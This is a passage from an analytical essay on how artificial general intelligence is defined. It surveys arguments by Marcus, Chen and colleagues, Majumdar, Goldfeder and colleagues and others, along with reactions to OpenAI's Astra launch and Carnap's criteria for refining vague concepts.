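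In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus also disputes the facts. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had written that leading models were competent at "pretty much any information task" that humans can do, as long as people can pose and answer it in ordinary language and measure the result. Marcus answers that the models could not reliably write a biography without making things up, or play chess at a grandmaster's level without illegal moves. These are fair counterexamples, since a judge can count the invented facts and illegal moves. The claim about information tasks was specific enough for somebody to find exceptions to it, unlike the claim that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI.

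Marcus's own definition, from May 2023, requires a system to be flexible and general, and at least as resourceful and reliable as people. Marcus reports that Goertzel and Legg approved it at the time. Like the others, it needs numerical thresholds before anyone can apply it, because people differ widely in reliability. Legg also co-wrote the 2007 formula and DeepMind's levels, so his approval shows that the three definitions are broadly compatible, but a system could easily meet one and not another.

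### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields are philosophy, machine learning and linguistics. They argued that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. They started from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and refined it by considering cases such as Einstein, aliens and oracles.

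Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that they first listed what general intelligence does not require. It need not be perfect, cover every field, work as a human brain does or exceed human ability. No individual person is perfect or masters every field, and people still count as generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues then sorted the evidence into three tiers:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
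- Expert level: gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They judged that the leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would exclude nearly every human. A March 2025 study provided experimental evidence for the first tier. Judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the real people.

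The comment also answers the complaint about arbitrary thresholds. In a passage that Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes, Chen and colleagues concede that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", but add that people can recognize clear cases without one. Humans have general intelligence, for example, and a pocket calculator doesn't. This is true of vague concepts in general. People can recognize a sand dune without knowing how many grains make a heap. But the method works only for clear cases, and language models probably aren't one, since four academics saw a need to argue in *Nature* that they have general intelligence.

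Daniel Story, one of the philosophers who commented on the article, pointed out that its definition of AGI changes during the argument. Chen and colleagues first define AGI by the tasks that humans can do. When critics say that some of those tasks need a body, Chen and colleagues reply that this is an anthropocentric bias, and that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent. Story answers that the alien might be intelligent without having AGI as they first defined it. Chen and colleagues could fix this by excluding physical tasks from the start, as Morris and colleagues do, but they would then have to defend that choice.

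A reader of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) complained that Chen and colleagues set a low standard where it suits them. They excuse a model from matching both the best physicists and the best number theorists because no human can, but no human has a model's memory, data or energy supply either. The reader compares this to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, measuring its path against a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight. The objection is fair if intelligence means achieving a lot with few resources. Chen and colleagues reject that definition, arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. By Chollet's definition, though, the faster learner is more intelligent, other things being equal. The same models can therefore meet one definition and fail another, and we could not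 choose between the definitions by testing the models' skill further.

### Does the mechanism matter?

Chen and colleagues argue that we infer other people's intelligence from what they do, without looking inside their heads to check that they understand, and that we should judge machines the same way. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied at Daily Nous that a large enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent. He argues that when we judge another person, we also know that a human brain is producing the answers, and that it would be irrational to ignore what we know about how a computer produces them. Legg and Hutter would call such a table intelligent. The example shows only that people's intuitions differ, and a language model isn't such a table because it can answer questions whose answers nobody has stored.

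Vannacci (2026) makes a related argument in *AI and the human mind*, a short reply in *Nature*. Engineers know that language models work by statistically predicting the next chunk of text, and Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain what the models do without assuming any intelligence. On this view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain. But engineers will presumably know the basic mechanism of any machine they build, and its behaviour will always come from that mechanism. Vannacci says AGI is possible in principle, yet it is hard to see how anyone could ever show that a machine met this standard. A complete account of the brain would raise the same doubt about people. Knowing that a model predicts the next chunk of text also explains very little about why it solves one problem and fails another, just as knowing that neurons fire explains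 little about a chess player.

Marcus and two colleagues also replied in *Nature*, and published a longer version online. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, make three main points:

- A high benchmark score is poor evidence of general intelligence, since companies train on material that resembles the tests.
- Similar behaviour can come from different processes. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, including photographs they have never seen, without being able to reason flexibly.
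- Chen and colleagues reach their verdict by redefining AGI, which used to mean robust, flexible competence in a wide range of environments.

Their best evidence is a study in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident verdicts. This is a real weakness, but it is a difference in behaviour, so a test that rewarded people and models for admitting uncertainty would detect it without anyone examining the mechanism.

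The charge that AGI has been redefined is less convincing. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter for the original meaning, but Legg and Hutter's definition is purely behavioural, since their formula counts only the rewards an agent receives. The early definitions also differed from one another.

Their economic evidence includes an estimate that AI will add no more than 0.66% to productivity over ten years. That estimate reflects how many tasks firms are likely to automate profitably, as well as what the models can do. They also played down AI's solutions to open mathematical problems as quick searches through existing techniques. This view has aged badly, since in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution from one of its internal models to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

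### "I think we're there"

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing, Brockman said he left readers to decide whether the model qualified as AGI, then added, "I think we're there." *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) gives OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI had used that wording in February 2023, but its Charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. Brockman did not say which definition he meant.

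*OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes more of the briefing, including Brockman's description of AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing". When someone asked whether this was a formal declaration, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. A kinder reading is that Brockman was being candid, since he offered a personal impression and described it as one. However, ending the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" made it sound less like a personal impression.

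*An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026) came out the next day, though Thompson and Brockman had recorded it before the launch. According to a Chinese summary, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”* (卜), Brockman said in the interview that most people's threshold for AGI would fall somewhere among the previous model, Astra and the next one. This is a sensible forecast of opinion but a very loose claim about Astra, because it would hold even if Astra fell short of that threshold.

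On 8 September Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, declared that "AGI has arrived". Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, with another 400,000 on the way, so Huang was praising a customer's product and, indirectly, his own. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was his second such declaration of the year. The first time, he pointed to the popularity of AI agents. Popularity isn't part of any of the main definitions of AGI, and if AGI had already arrived, Astra's release can't have brought it about.

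### What Astra's tests covered

Two days after Huang's statement, the AGI Society, which publishes research on AGI, observed that neither man had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It then compared measurements of Astra with the tests researchers have proposed since Turing's imitation game.

Astra's results were impressive but uneven. Its best score on ARC-AGI-3 was nearly perfect, and OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Astra scored lower on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer (72.6%), Terminal-Bench 4.0, which involves working through a command line (57.9%), and AutomationBench (41.4%). These percentages alone don't measure how close Astra is to a human. Its 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, where specialists wrote questions from their own fields, is far more than any one person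 would be likely to get, but a similar score on a test of everyday computer use might be well below average.

Nobody had tested Astra against many of the older proposals. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the AGI Society could list only evidence from earlier GPT models. To pass the Lovelace Test, a system must originate something that its designers can't explain by its design, which is close to the evidence that Vannacci demands. Whether earlier GPT models seem to pass depends on what counts as an explanation, because their designers can always describe the process that produced a poem but usually can't explain why the model wrote that poem and not another.

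Other proposals require a body, such as Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine must walk into a stranger's kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Nils Nilsson's employment test concerns the jobs people are paid to do. A system could pass any one of these tests and fail the rest, so a longer table of results would not establish whether it is AGI, and the society did not offer a verdict. It made a similar point about the Navier–Stokes proof. A more capable internal model had found the proof, which Astra then formalized and checked, and what several systems can do together isn't evidence of what one of them can do alone.

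Two researchers who had worked towards AGI since the field's early days were unconvinced by current systems, for different reasons. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to consume the whole internet. It would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet still learn and reason better. This standard is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence but much stricter, because humans would fail it by definition.

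Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it did only things he could do himself, but faster. He still thought it lacked a creative spark. But if a machine can do an experienced AI researcher's computer work faster than the researcher can, it is well past the average human at that work. The missing spark is therefore the more serious objection, and it would need its own test.

### A bet with the terms fixed in advance

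Marcus has gone further than most critics in saying what would change his mind. On 30 December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks and agree that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage gives $20,000. They describe four of the tasks as fit for ordinary adults, two for experts and four for the most proficient humans, and the order of their list suggests this grouping:

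| Expected of | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write an engaging short biography or obituary with no made-up facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar; make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

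The terms are better than those of most definitions. Two people with opposite expectations agreed on them three years ahead, and judges acceptable to both will decide the result. A single system need not do everything, but ten completely separate ones would not count. Tailoring a system to a task must stay within a modest budget, roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The two left out physical tasks so that the result would not depend on advances in robotics. The judges have broad discretion and will still have to decide what "Pulitzer-caliber" means.

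The threshold of eight is very high, because a system that completed all six tasks in the first two rows would still need two from the last. Hardly anybody could do those six and also two from the last row, such as writing a prize-worthy novel and making a Nobel-worthy discovery. Passing would therefore be strong evidence of general ability, as Marcus and Brundage say, but failing would show little, because almost every human would fail too.

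Marcus had earlier set a lower bar in a bet he offered to Elon Musk, which required success at three tasks out of five (Marcus, 2022). The tasks included understanding films, understanding novels, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and converting proofs. A system that could handle only films, novels and proofs would have met that condition, but it would score three out of ten in the later bet. Marcus writes that other people's goalposts have moved and his have not. His one-sentence definition has stayed the same, but the number of tasks he attaches to it has changed, and he has not published a finding that would explain why eight out of ten is the better test.

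*On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus as writing, after Astra's launch, that as far as he knew no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. The bet, however, is about what is technically feasible by the deadline, whether or not anyone has tried it. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is at least relevant to the last task. The proposed test for that task is to convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics without a failure. One proof falls well short of this test, but anyone with access to the model and 20 suitable papers could run it before the end of 2027.

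## Whether AGI can be defined scientifically at all

Marcus and Brundage's bet makes sense only if careful wording can settle whether AI has become general. Some critics doubt that any wording could. In an essay in *Science*, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell (2024) quotes a prominent colleague who calls the concept "unscientific" and thinks people should be embarrassed to use the term. Critics mean different things by "unscientific", and some of their arguments are much better than others.

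### Value judgments in definitions of intelligence

*Unsocial Intelligence*, by Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Leif Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart, argues that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling a firefighter brave, for example, describes what she did and also praises it. The paper argues that anyone who defines intelligence therefore has to decide which behaviour is desirable, and that defining AGI also involves judging which technology is worth building. It concludes that how to define AGI is a political and social question, which researchers tend to mistake for a technical one.

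Their best example is about goals. Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent on how well it achieves its goals, whatever they are, so a machine that was very good at turning the world into paperclips could rate very high. Someone else might define intelligence to include judging which goals are worth pursuing. By that definition, a machine that questioned a pointless assignment could be more intelligent than one that carried it out. No experiment could show which definition is right, and developers would probably build different machines depending on which one they adopted.

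Some of the other examples are weaker. The paper says that choosing whether AGI must think as humans do is value-laden, partly because the choice affects which research gets funded. But it accepts in a footnote that whether humanlike results require humanlike processes is an empirical question, which a definition shouldn't settle. If affecting research funding is enough to make a term value-laden, then "dark matter" is value-laden too, and the charge isn't specific to intelligence.

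Research can be scientific even if it uses a definition that contains a clear value judgment. The three authors write that they "don't see value-laden assumptions as a flaw", and they name health as another thick concept. In 2017 American cardiologists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. This change alone raised the share of American adults with the condition from about 32% to about 46%. Deciding how much extra risk justifies a diagnosis and daily pills is a value judgment. But the size of the risk at each pressure is an empirical question, and in a trial with more than 9,000 patients, fewer people died when doctors aimed for a lower pressure.

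The history of medicine also supports the critics' worry. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, which presented a moral judgment as a medical one. The judgment would have been easier to challenge if it had been stated openly, though no more right. *Unsocial Intelligence* gives OpenAI's Charter some credit on this point, since "economically valuable" at least makes clear what the company was measuring.

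The comparison with blood pressure only goes so far. Nearly everyone agrees that strokes are bad, so doctors can set a threshold based on the risk of stroke, but people want a definition of AGI for different purposes, such as forecasting unemployment or deciding when a model is dangerous. Morris and colleagues hoped that one common language would serve for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. *Unsocial Intelligence* questions whether the best standard for one of these purposes would be the best for the others. That doubt seems right, and it is a reason to have several definitions, each tied to an outcome that researchers can observe.

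### Disputes that never end

Aguilera Briones connects the dispute over AGI with the British philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept. Gallie had in mind terms from politics, art and morality. People keep disagreeing about how to apply them because the terms mix description with approval, not because anyone is confused.

AGI fits this idea only partly. One of Gallie's conditions is that people in a dispute recognize a shared example, just as people who argue about modern art might all accept Rembrandt as an example of art. The human mind is the obvious example for AGI, but some researchers deny that human intelligence is general. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, and relies only on the prediction that evidence about capabilities won't end the dispute by itself. The reaction to Astra fits that prediction.

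Researchers can prove exact results about a concept even if they never agree on its definition. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) gives privacy and fairness as examples of contested concepts, and there is some good mathematics about fairness. Suppose a court uses a program to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend. One definition of fairness requires flagged people to reoffend at the same rate in every group. Another requires the program to wrongly flag people equally often in every group, and to wrongly clear them equally often too. Researchers have proved that an imperfect program generally can't satisfy both definitions if the groups reoffend at different rates.

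The proof shows what the court gives up with each definition, though it doesn't settle which one the court should choose. Nobody could have proved it without making both definitions precise. Researchers could study definitions of AGI in the same way, for example by finding out whether a system that got full marks under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition would also outperform people at most paid work.

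### Whether the goal of AGI leads to bad science

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper, describes six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals. The trap most relevant to definitions is bad science. Its 16 authors argue that AI research already suffers from vague claims that nobody can refute, and that AGI makes this worse because it has no scientifically grounded definition. They also worry that researchers present exploration as confirmation. Someone who tries a model on twenty puzzles and notices that it is good at three has found a lead. To confirm it, they would have to predict how the model will do on new puzzles of the same three kinds and then run the test.

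The complaint about vague claims is well founded. The paper lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including how many tasks a system can do, whether it can be trained to do any task, and how well it handles data unlike its training data. If a researcher calls a system "more general" without saying which meaning they intend, the claim is hard to prove wrong.

There is much less evidence that the goal of AGI makes matters worse. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticize researchers who credited a model with "imagination" because it could link objects to a wider visual context, and others who made inflated claims about "world models". These are good examples of loose psychological language, but researchers could keep using it even if everyone stopped pursuing AGI. A proper test would compare papers that invoke AGI with similar papers that don't, and count how many in each group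 state in advance what result would count against their claims. Some research on general ability already meets this standard. Zhu, for instance, set a threshold beforehand and reported missing it by a tenth of a point.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit they can't rule out that better definitions could fix these problems, but they argue that "intelligence" and "generality" have such attractive associations that even careful researchers would feed the hype. That may well be true, but it is mainly a reason not to make AGI the field's goal. Researchers can measure how general a system is without trying to maximize it, just as governments can measure economic output without making growth their only aim.

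Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that if the field must have one overall goal, it should be supporting and benefiting human beings. This goal is openly a value judgment, which they would count in its favour. But it is at least as vague as AGI, and it doesn't meet their own recommendation that researchers describe goals in "highly specific" language.

### Testing a system that has no defined scope

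Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres object to AGI on engineering grounds. Their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, contrasts systems for specific uses with "undefined systems like 'AGI'", which nobody can properly test for safety. Engineers test a product under its standard operating conditions, such as a lift's maximum load and number of floors. A system that is supposed to work in any environment has no such conditions. Without them, as Jaiswal (2025) summarizes the argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, nobody can design tests to establish what people should and shouldn't use the system for.

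Engineers can't test every possible input even when a system's scope is narrow. A calculator that multiplies two ten-digit numbers has nearly 10^20 possible inputs, so its makers check a sample and rely on their knowledge of the circuits for the rest. Testers know much less about why a language model works, so they depend far more on the sample.

Testers can still learn a lot from a sample of tasks. If a system completes 300 randomly chosen tasks without a failure, they can be about 95% confident that it would fail fewer than one in a hundred tasks from the same source. That is probably enough to judge ability, but far from enough to judge safety if one failure could kill someone, because showing a failure rate below one in a million takes about three million tasks without a failure. The objection is therefore stronger against claims that an AGI is safe than against claims that a system is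 an AGI.

Results on the sample also don't show how a system would perform on tasks from a different source. Societies handle this problem in people by certifying them for one job at a time, so passing a medical exam doesn't entitle a surgeon to fly a plane. Regulators could likewise approve a general system separately for each use. This would concede much of Gebru and Torres's argument, since each approval would have a defined scope. But several definitions of AGI already state a scope, such as the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues, and the argument doesn't show that those definitions are untestable.

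### Generality relative to a choice of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, turns the dependence on a source of tasks into a formal argument. A claim that a system is AGI has to take this form:

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

- A is the agent.
- T is the family of tasks it might face.
- μ (mu) is the task distribution, which gives the probability of each task.
- Π (capital pi) measures how well the agent does a task.
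- B is its budget of computing, memory, data, time and tools.

The agent must satisfy nine conditions. Breadth matters most for the argument. It requires the agent to reach a pass mark on at least a share 1 − δ of the tasks drawn from μ, so if δ (delta) is 5%, the agent must pass at least 95% of them. Other conditions require it to learn from earlier tasks, cope with small changes and judge its own chances of success accurately.

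Majumdar's first theorem is that the same agent can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. Majumdar proves this by picking a task that the agent does well and a task that it does badly, then giving all the probability to one or the other. Nobody would accept either distribution as a test of generality, because each covers only one task. It would be more interesting to show that the verdict can change between two distributions that both look reasonable. The imaginary town with five kinds of work is a small example, because the same system passed when the work was weighted by hours and failed when it was weighted by wages.

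The theorem on fragility is supposed to show that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can destroy AGI. The proof mixes in a task that the agent fails, but it works only if that task's share is larger than δ. Suppose again that δ is 5%, and that an agent fails 1% of the original tasks. If testers replace one task in a thousand with a task it fails, its failure rate rises to about 1.1%, and it still passes. It loses its status only after they replace about 4% of the tasks. An agent right at the threshold could lose its status through a tiny change, but that is true of any test with a pass mark.

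Majumdar also proves that no program can correctly determine, for every possible agent, whether the agent is AGI by examining its code. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which rules out a general procedure for deciding almost any question about what programs do. The theorem also applies to whether a program sorts lists correctly, yet programmers often prove that particular programs do. If there are finitely many tasks, each with a time limit, testers can run the agent on all of them. The result is therefore no special obstacle to testing for AGI.

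A definition of AGI still has to state the tasks and the budget, but this requirement doesn't make the concept unscientific. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground, and physicists say which they mean. Majumdar calls forecasts of AGI's arrival category errors unless they specify the task distribution. That criticism is fair when someone says only "AGI by 2030". However, the Forecasting Research Institute told its panel which occupations and tasks counted, what share of them a system had to do, how well and at what cost, which comes close to what Majumdar asks for.

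### Replacing AGI with adaptability

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, would drop the term. The group includes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. They require a useful definition to be feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess, and they find one fault in each definition they examine:

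| Definition | Fault | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not consistent | Human thinking isn't general |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind: nearly any cognitive task that humans can do | Not consistent | Considers only humans and leaves out physical tasks |
| Chollet | Not consistent | He calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense |
| OpenAI's Charter, credited to Morris and colleagues | Not consistent | Covers only work with economic value |
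| OpenAI's Charter, credited to OpenAI | Not assessable | The set of tasks keeps growing |
| Morris and colleagues | Not feasible | Performing well at everything would take unlimited resources |
| Legg and Hutter | Not feasible | The same, for every environment a computer could simulate |

The Charter's definition appears twice, with a different fault each time. The two rows don't contradict each other, because Goldfeder and colleagues say that some definitions have several faults and that they list only one for each, but the repetition makes six definitions look like seven.

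The charge of inconsistency depends on what "general" means. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is bad at chess by any objective standard, because ordinary computers beat him easily. In their view, people seem general only because they don't notice what they can't do. Hassabis objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, since a brain could in principle learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people, with limited time and memory, can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

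Any AGI would have limits, as every physical machine does. If "general" meant "able to do everything", nothing could be general, and the word would be useless. "General" in AGI can instead mean able to do a much wider range of tasks than a specialized system, just as a general store sells a much wider range of goods than a shoe shop without selling everything.

Legg and Hutter's formula gives every agent a score, even one that does badly in some environments. Calling their definition infeasible mistakes this score for a threshold that an agent must reach. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method beats the others on average when all possible problems are weighted equally. The theorem doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's score, because they give simple environments far more weight than complicated ones.

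As a replacement, the paper proposes superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), which is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. The measure is how quickly a system acquires new skills. Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to Chollet's, except that they don't call it general and don't want to measure progress specifically against humans.

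The definition of SAI doesn't easily meet its authors' own criteria. Taken literally, it isn't feasible, because no machine can do better than draw against a child who has mastered noughts and crosses. The abstract has a weaker version that covers only "anything important that we can do". Somebody then has to decide what is important, just as somebody has to decide which tasks outside the human range have "utility". Goldfeder and colleagues leave the definition of utility to others because they consider it largely separate from their argument.

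The SAI measure depends on a judgment about which skills matter. Suppose one system learns to read X-rays in a day and to draft contracts in a month, while another takes a month for X-rays and a day for contracts. Which is more adaptable depends on which skill matters more. *Unsocial Intelligence* describes this kind of value judgment. Changing the reference machine in Legg and Hutter's formula can similarly reverse which system ranks higher. Calling a system "superhuman" also requires measuring humans. Unlike Chollet's definition, the SAI measure makes no allowance for earlier training, so a system that has already practised something very similar will look like a fast learner.

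SAI has the advantage that researchers can measure learning speed once they agree on the tasks, but agreeing on the tasks was also the hard part of defining AGI.

### When vagueness becomes a problem

Some people accept that AGI is vague and think it was a good term anyway. In *The term "AGI" is almost useless at this point*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. She points out that love, justice and freedom are fuzzy too, and that people use these words successfully as long as listeners roughly understand them. In the early 2000s people used AGI to distinguish the idea from narrow programs, and the details didn't matter. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared the term to driving towards the Bay Area. A driver leaving Chicago doesn't need to know whether the destination is San Francisco or Oakland, but has to decide before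 reaching the bridge.

A vague term does little harm as long as every reasonable way of making it precise gives the same answer. In 2005, practically any definition of AGI would have excluded every existing program. By the beginning of 2026, that was no longer true. The policy analyst Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5 more or less qualified as AGI, at least by the standard in OpenAI's Charter. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that Ajeya Cotra edits, disagreed and called for clearer milestones.

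Toner's post explains why AI could meet some definitions of AGI years before others: it is far better at some things than at others. If it had advanced evenly, from the level of a preschooler to that of a high-school student and then a PhD graduate, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time.

Todd writes in *Do we already have AGI?* that the point of a definition is to pick out an important concept. He doesn't mind people calling Claude Opus 4.6 an AGI, but he also describes a stricter threshold, at which an employer would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job, and says that AI clearly hadn't reached it. Both thresholds are worth watching, and giving them separate names would largely end the argument over which one to call AGI. For AI far beyond today's, Toner's post suggests "superintelligence", a term that is also fuzzy but still helpful because such AI is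 far enough away. People would presumably need to replace that term too once AI got close to superintelligence.

Hanna and Bender are less forgiving, because they think the vagueness benefits people who sell the technology. Without a clear definition, it is hard to hold anyone to a promise of AGI. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta was trying to build AGI, said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* recounts that companies like OpenAI took up the term in the 2010s as shorthand and later made it central to their marketing. Hanna and Bender add that promises of AGI helped motivate Stargate, an enormous data-centre project, and a vote in the US House of Representatives to block state regulation of AI for ten years.

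The possibility that sellers profit from a vague term is a good reason to distrust their announcements, but it doesn't show that a scientific definition is impossible. If they do profit, a precise definition that outsiders could test would reduce their advantage, which is a reason to write one. Their interests also may not explain the vagueness, since psychologists with no product to sell have argued about the meaning of intelligence for a century.

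### Refining a concept along with its instruments

Mitchell thinks that only "long-term scientific investigation" of intelligence will settle what AGI means, not intuition, lawsuits or media debates. History supports her view. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrongly predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Other scholars thought that a machine would need general human-level intelligence to beat people at chess. Deep Blue won without it, which shows that some claims about general intelligence can be refuted.

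Researchers can start measuring before they have a finished theory. People were using early thermometers in the 1600s, but William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, didn't propose a temperature scale based on the theory of heat until 1848. In between, measurements with thermometers helped change the concept of heat. In the 1760s, the Scottish chemist Joseph Black studied how melting ice absorbs a great deal of heat while a thermometer in it stays at the same reading. This meant that how hot something is and how much heat it has taken in are different quantities, a distinction that people trying to define heat in 1650 would have been unlikely to discover because the two were often treated as one.

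Something similar may be happening with general intelligence. ARC Prize tried to measure how well a system learns an unfamiliar game, and Astra's two scores showed that working out the game and carrying one's reasoning from move to move are separable abilities. On this view, the early definitions are crude instruments that can be useful even if they are wrong, as long as researchers revise them when the results don't fit.

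Temperature was easier for physicists to measure than AGI is for AI researchers. Ice melts at practically the same temperature in every laboratory, which gave physicists a fixed point, whereas a human baseline depends on which humans take the test. AI companies also can and do train their models on material that resembles the tests, which can raise the scores, and physicists had no similar problem with ice.

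AGI may also not correspond to any single quantity. According to Mitchell, most cognitive scientists would agree that intelligence is a complex mixture of general and specialized abilities, most of them adapted to a particular way of life, rather than something that can be measured on one scale and turned up or down. If the same is true of machines, better instruments will produce more and more separate measurements. Scientists could then understand machine intelligence very well and still be unable to date the arrival of AGI.

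## Standards for a definition of general intelligence

Physicists spent two centuries improving the concept of temperature without having to prove the early definitions false. If definitions of AGI can improve in the same way, people need standards other than truth to compare them. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed the best-known list of such standards in 1950, while trying to define probability. Others have since applied his list to intelligence or written their own.

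### Carnap's four criteria

Carnap used the word "explication" for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. He saw little sense in asking whether an explication is right or wrong. Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, quotes him as asking instead "whether the proposed solution is satisfactory". Carnap had four criteria for this:

- **Similarity:** people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one, though considerable differences are allowed.
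- **Exactness:** the new concept has clear rules of use that connect it to other scientific concepts.
- **Fruitfulness:** it helps researchers to formulate general laws.
- **Simplicity:** it is as simple as the other three criteria permit.

Carnap gave the example of fish, a concept that included whales until zoologists replaced it with one that leaves them out. The new concept is less similar to the old one but more fruitful, because many more generalizations are true of the animals it covers. A new concept can, however, give up too much similarity. Chen imagines defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, which would be exact and simple but would no longer be about intelligence.

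The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that an explication doesn't solve the original problem and only manages "to change the subject". Someone who asks whether GPT-6 Astra is as intelligent as a person, and is told its score on a set of games, may fairly feel that the score answers a different question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, so a clearer question is an improvement.

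Carnap's work on probability supports this reply. As Chen recounts, Carnap noticed that scholars who disagreed about the definition of probability were often talking about two different things. Someone who says that a coin will probably land heads about half the time is describing how often something happens. A historian who says that a king was probably murdered is describing how strongly the evidence supports a claim. Carnap thought no broader concept could cover both, so he named them separately. People who argue about AGI may also be talking about different things if one means a machine that can do most jobs and another means a machine that learns as quickly as a person.

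### Two authors who used the same criteria

The AI researcher Pei Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, applies Carnap's criteria to intelligence. For similarity, he requires a definition to include ordinary humans, allow for animals and machines, and exclude a program that only sorts a list. For exactness, he rejects definitions that rely on equally vague words such as "mind" or "thinking". He expects a fruitful definition to help designers decide which features of the human mind to reproduce and which to ignore. He values simplicity because a simple concept is easier to use.

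Wang defines intelligence as "the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment" while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. A doctor in a crowded emergency room has to adapt in this way, because she can't run every test or make the patients wait, and she may see a condition she has never treated. A calculator adding two numbers has all the knowledge and time it needs, so by this definition it shows no intelligence.

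Wang uses "adaptation" to mean the attempt to adapt, whether or not it succeeds. If a system learns sensibly from its past and then fails because the world changes, the failure doesn't count against its intelligence. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), one of several published commentaries, suggests giving task success a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to how people talk about animals and human experts. This seems right. If two doctors both try hard to adapt and one correctly diagnoses far more patients, most people would want a definition of intelligence to reflect that difference.

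Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, complains that Wang defines only intelligence, not AI, and that his definition is really a theory of intelligence. The second complaint is less damaging than it sounds, because a concept that helps to formulate general laws will usually contain some theory. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, describes Wang's article as arguing for both a definition and an associated research project, Wang's reasoning system NARS. Wang wants a definition to guide research, so his naturally suits his own project, but this also makes him a poor judge of how fruitful the definition is.

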